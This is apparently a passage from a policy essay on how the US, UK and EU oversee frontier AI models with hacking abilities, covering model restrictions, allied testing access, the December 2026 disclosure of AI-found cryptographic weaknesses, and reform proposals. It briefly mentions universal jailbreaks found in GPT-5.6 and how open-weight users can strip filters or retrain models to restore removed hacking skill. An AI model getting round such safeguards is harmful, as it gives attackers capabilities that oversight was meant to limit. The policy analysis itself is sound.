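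This is the clearest failure of the five, but it has little to do with whether developers take part voluntarily. A voluntary scheme can have published criteria, and OpenAI's identity checks are a partial example.

### Similar treatment for similar companies

The US government has restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI. It forced Anthropic's models offline and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It also asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. All six companies that signed the September accord made the same commitments.

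The June controls are the main evidence on the other side, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next month even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in it. Officials also reportedly exempted open-weight models from the review framework.

There may be good reasons for each difference, but without a published standard, the companies treated more harshly cannot check whether there are. There may also be more cases that are not publicly known. The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, according to Constantin's summary of the Axios report, which does not name them.

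The harshest treatment came from a binding order, so voluntary cooperation was not to blame for it. A law could make equal treatment more likely by setting a standard and requiring written reasons. The export control statute did not help Anthropic in either way.

### Access that allies can rely on

Allies have eventually received considerable access. ENISA has tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's latest models, and within weeks the White House reportedly dropped its objection to early testing by AISI. Some organisations in friendly countries have been able to use Mythos Preview since June.

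Foreign users and testers could not rely on keeping their access. The June controls cut off foreign users in one evening, "with absolutely no European say at all", as CEPS put it. British testers lost and apparently regained their early access through private conversations, and received no published promise either time. A hospital network or a central bank cannot plan its defences around a tool that a foreign government may withdraw without notice.

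Allied governments have few ways to protect their access to these models, since a company can respond to a British or European law by not selling its model there. Only the US government can promise not to interrupt access, and a future administration could withdraw that promise unless Congress made it law.

### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords private on the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

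The companies told the US government first. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and then consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, but they have not published the dates of the discoveries. Axios reported that talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer and that Google also took part, to a lesser extent.

The public first heard of the discoveries from the government on 2 December. In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies, in consultation with the companies, assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That assessment therefore relies partly on the judgement of the companies that made the discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators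 of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The prime minister's office endorsed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

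The companies and governments have not named the affected algorithms, explained the methods, or made clear whether the discoveries break an algorithm or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the disclosure as "messy and confusing" and says the missing details led to speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

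Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published unrelated research on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had shared those results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before making them public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had also publicly described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

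None of the published findings put a system in use at practical risk, which is a sensible reason for treating the December findings differently. Publishing the methods behind the December findings could help attackers before anyone has replaced the affected algorithms. The case for withholding the dates is weaker, and without them outsiders cannot check what "promptly" meant. The companies also did not mention any review of the secret findings by outside cryptographers.

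The episode is still some of the best evidence in favour of voluntary cooperation on reporting. The models were unreleased and no attack had occurred, so the EU's AI Act and the American state laws probably did not require a report. Two competitors reported anyway and then published a joint statement.

The result for allies is more mixed. Britain received the warning, but from an intelligence partner that decides what to pass on, and nothing public suggests that AISI examined the models. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that officials and researchers elsewhere in Europe fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether European systems are secure.

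The NSA's double role as spy and defender makes that fear reasonable, but its conduct here is some evidence against it. The agency urged its own side to stop using vulnerable methods and, according to the Axios report, warned the public earlier than the companies had expected. However, it did not name the algorithms, so foreign governments cannot judge for themselves which of their systems to replace first.

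Accounts also differ on whether the government tried to stop the research. The Axios report says that the administration asked the companies to pause it and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed reports that it made such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may have been replying to officials, or only to public calls for limits on such work.

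### Which failures a law would cure

Some of the failures come from relying on companies' consent. A law could fix these for the companies it covers, as the AI Act has begun to do in Europe.

Secrecy is a separate problem from whether a scheme is voluntary. The White House could publish most of its framework and still keep the scheme voluntary. A statute doesn't guarantee openness, since the Commission has binding powers but has said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A law helps if it specifically requires publication, as the FRONTIER Act would for a final order restricting a model.

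Regulators with legal power also need people who know how to test models. The AI Office has the right to evaluate them but few specialists to do it. In the US, CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period when they were most needed. Britain, by contrast, has a well-funded institute with no statutory powers. If Congress or Parliament required testing without providing enough money for testers, developers might wait longer for a worse review.

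It is harder to judge how well voluntary cooperation would work with no threat behind it. Since 12 June, every American developer has known that Commerce can take a model offline. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the NSA's oversight to "a secret regulatory regime". The White House says release decisions belong entirely to companies, but it has reportedly rejected models. Developers' good behaviour since June is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate if they felt free to refuse.

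The cooperation before June suggests that voluntary arrangements were enough to get the largest American developers to show models to American and British testers. They have not been enough for deciding who else gets a model, and they gave allies no firm commitments. A law could set minimum requirements in both areas, but only an American law could reliably bind the US government.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

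Two objections to the US review could be addressed without waiting for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. The Federation also objects that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners.

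Its first proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

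The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the Federation considers their existing work for the agencies involved an advantage. A centre may hesitate to tell a major client that the client's test is wrong. A second group of experts could still catch technical errors, and a written disagreement would leave a record for Congress or a court.

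Adding another assessor would also take time, and the review period is at most 30 days. The Federation thinks the extra cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That seems plausible if the centres check the test itself in advance, but less so if they have to repeat the test on every new model within the 30 days.

The proposal on trusted partners would cost less and do more. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could use them to check whether it was eligible and what it was missing. The government could still keep the names of approved partners secret.

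Officials could still show favouritism by applying published criteria selectively, so rejected applicants would need written reasons and a way to appeal to someone else. Neither proposal deals with export controls or foreign testers. The Commerce Department could still take a model offline after an outside assessor had cleared it, and AISI would still depend on the US government's goodwill.

### How much time restriction buys

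Even a well-run restriction is useful only until another developer offers the same abilities to everyone. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months". In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a letter with a similar warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These companies benefit from urgency because they sell defensive tools and AI models, but the agencies have less to gain from it.

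CEPS estimated in June that open models were about six months behind closed ones. That gap matters more than the two weeks between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI could still keep filters on its model, whereas users can remove them from an open model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a good test of how long the lead lasts. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

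Moonshot's precaution therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, about a sixth. The model kept the rest, which fits AISI's view that hacking skill comes with general progress in programming. Removing much more of the hacking ability might make a model worse at ordinary programming, and few companies would do that if their competitors did not.

Removing training data has an advantage over a filter because a clever prompt cannot extract material the model never learned. But someone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on what Moonshot left out, so the 81% probably understates what a determined attacker could get from the model.

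One score does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview, which may still be better at attacking well-defended systems. If the two are roughly comparable, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about seven months before a similar model became available without enforceable limits, and longer if they are not. CEPS had suggested that open developers might gradually adopt safer habits because of pressure on their reputations and market access. Moonshot's decision is a small sign of this, though the new model is still far more capable at hacking than the one it replaced.

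Seven months is useful to an organisation that can act quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Volunteer maintainers had a harder time. Two days before Moonshot published its weights, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. A month of a paid programmer's time would have helped those projects more than extending the restriction by a month.

Replacing cryptography takes even longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and an order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, but older equipment will be slower to change. If another developer finds the same weaknesses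 within a year, many systems will still be using the affected algorithms.

New encryption will come too late for some data, whatever the deadline. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. The data's owner cannot re-encrypt a copy that a foreign government has already stored. If that copy relies on one of the weak algorithms, the data stays private only if Anthropic, OpenAI and the governments they told keep the methods secret and nobody else finds them.
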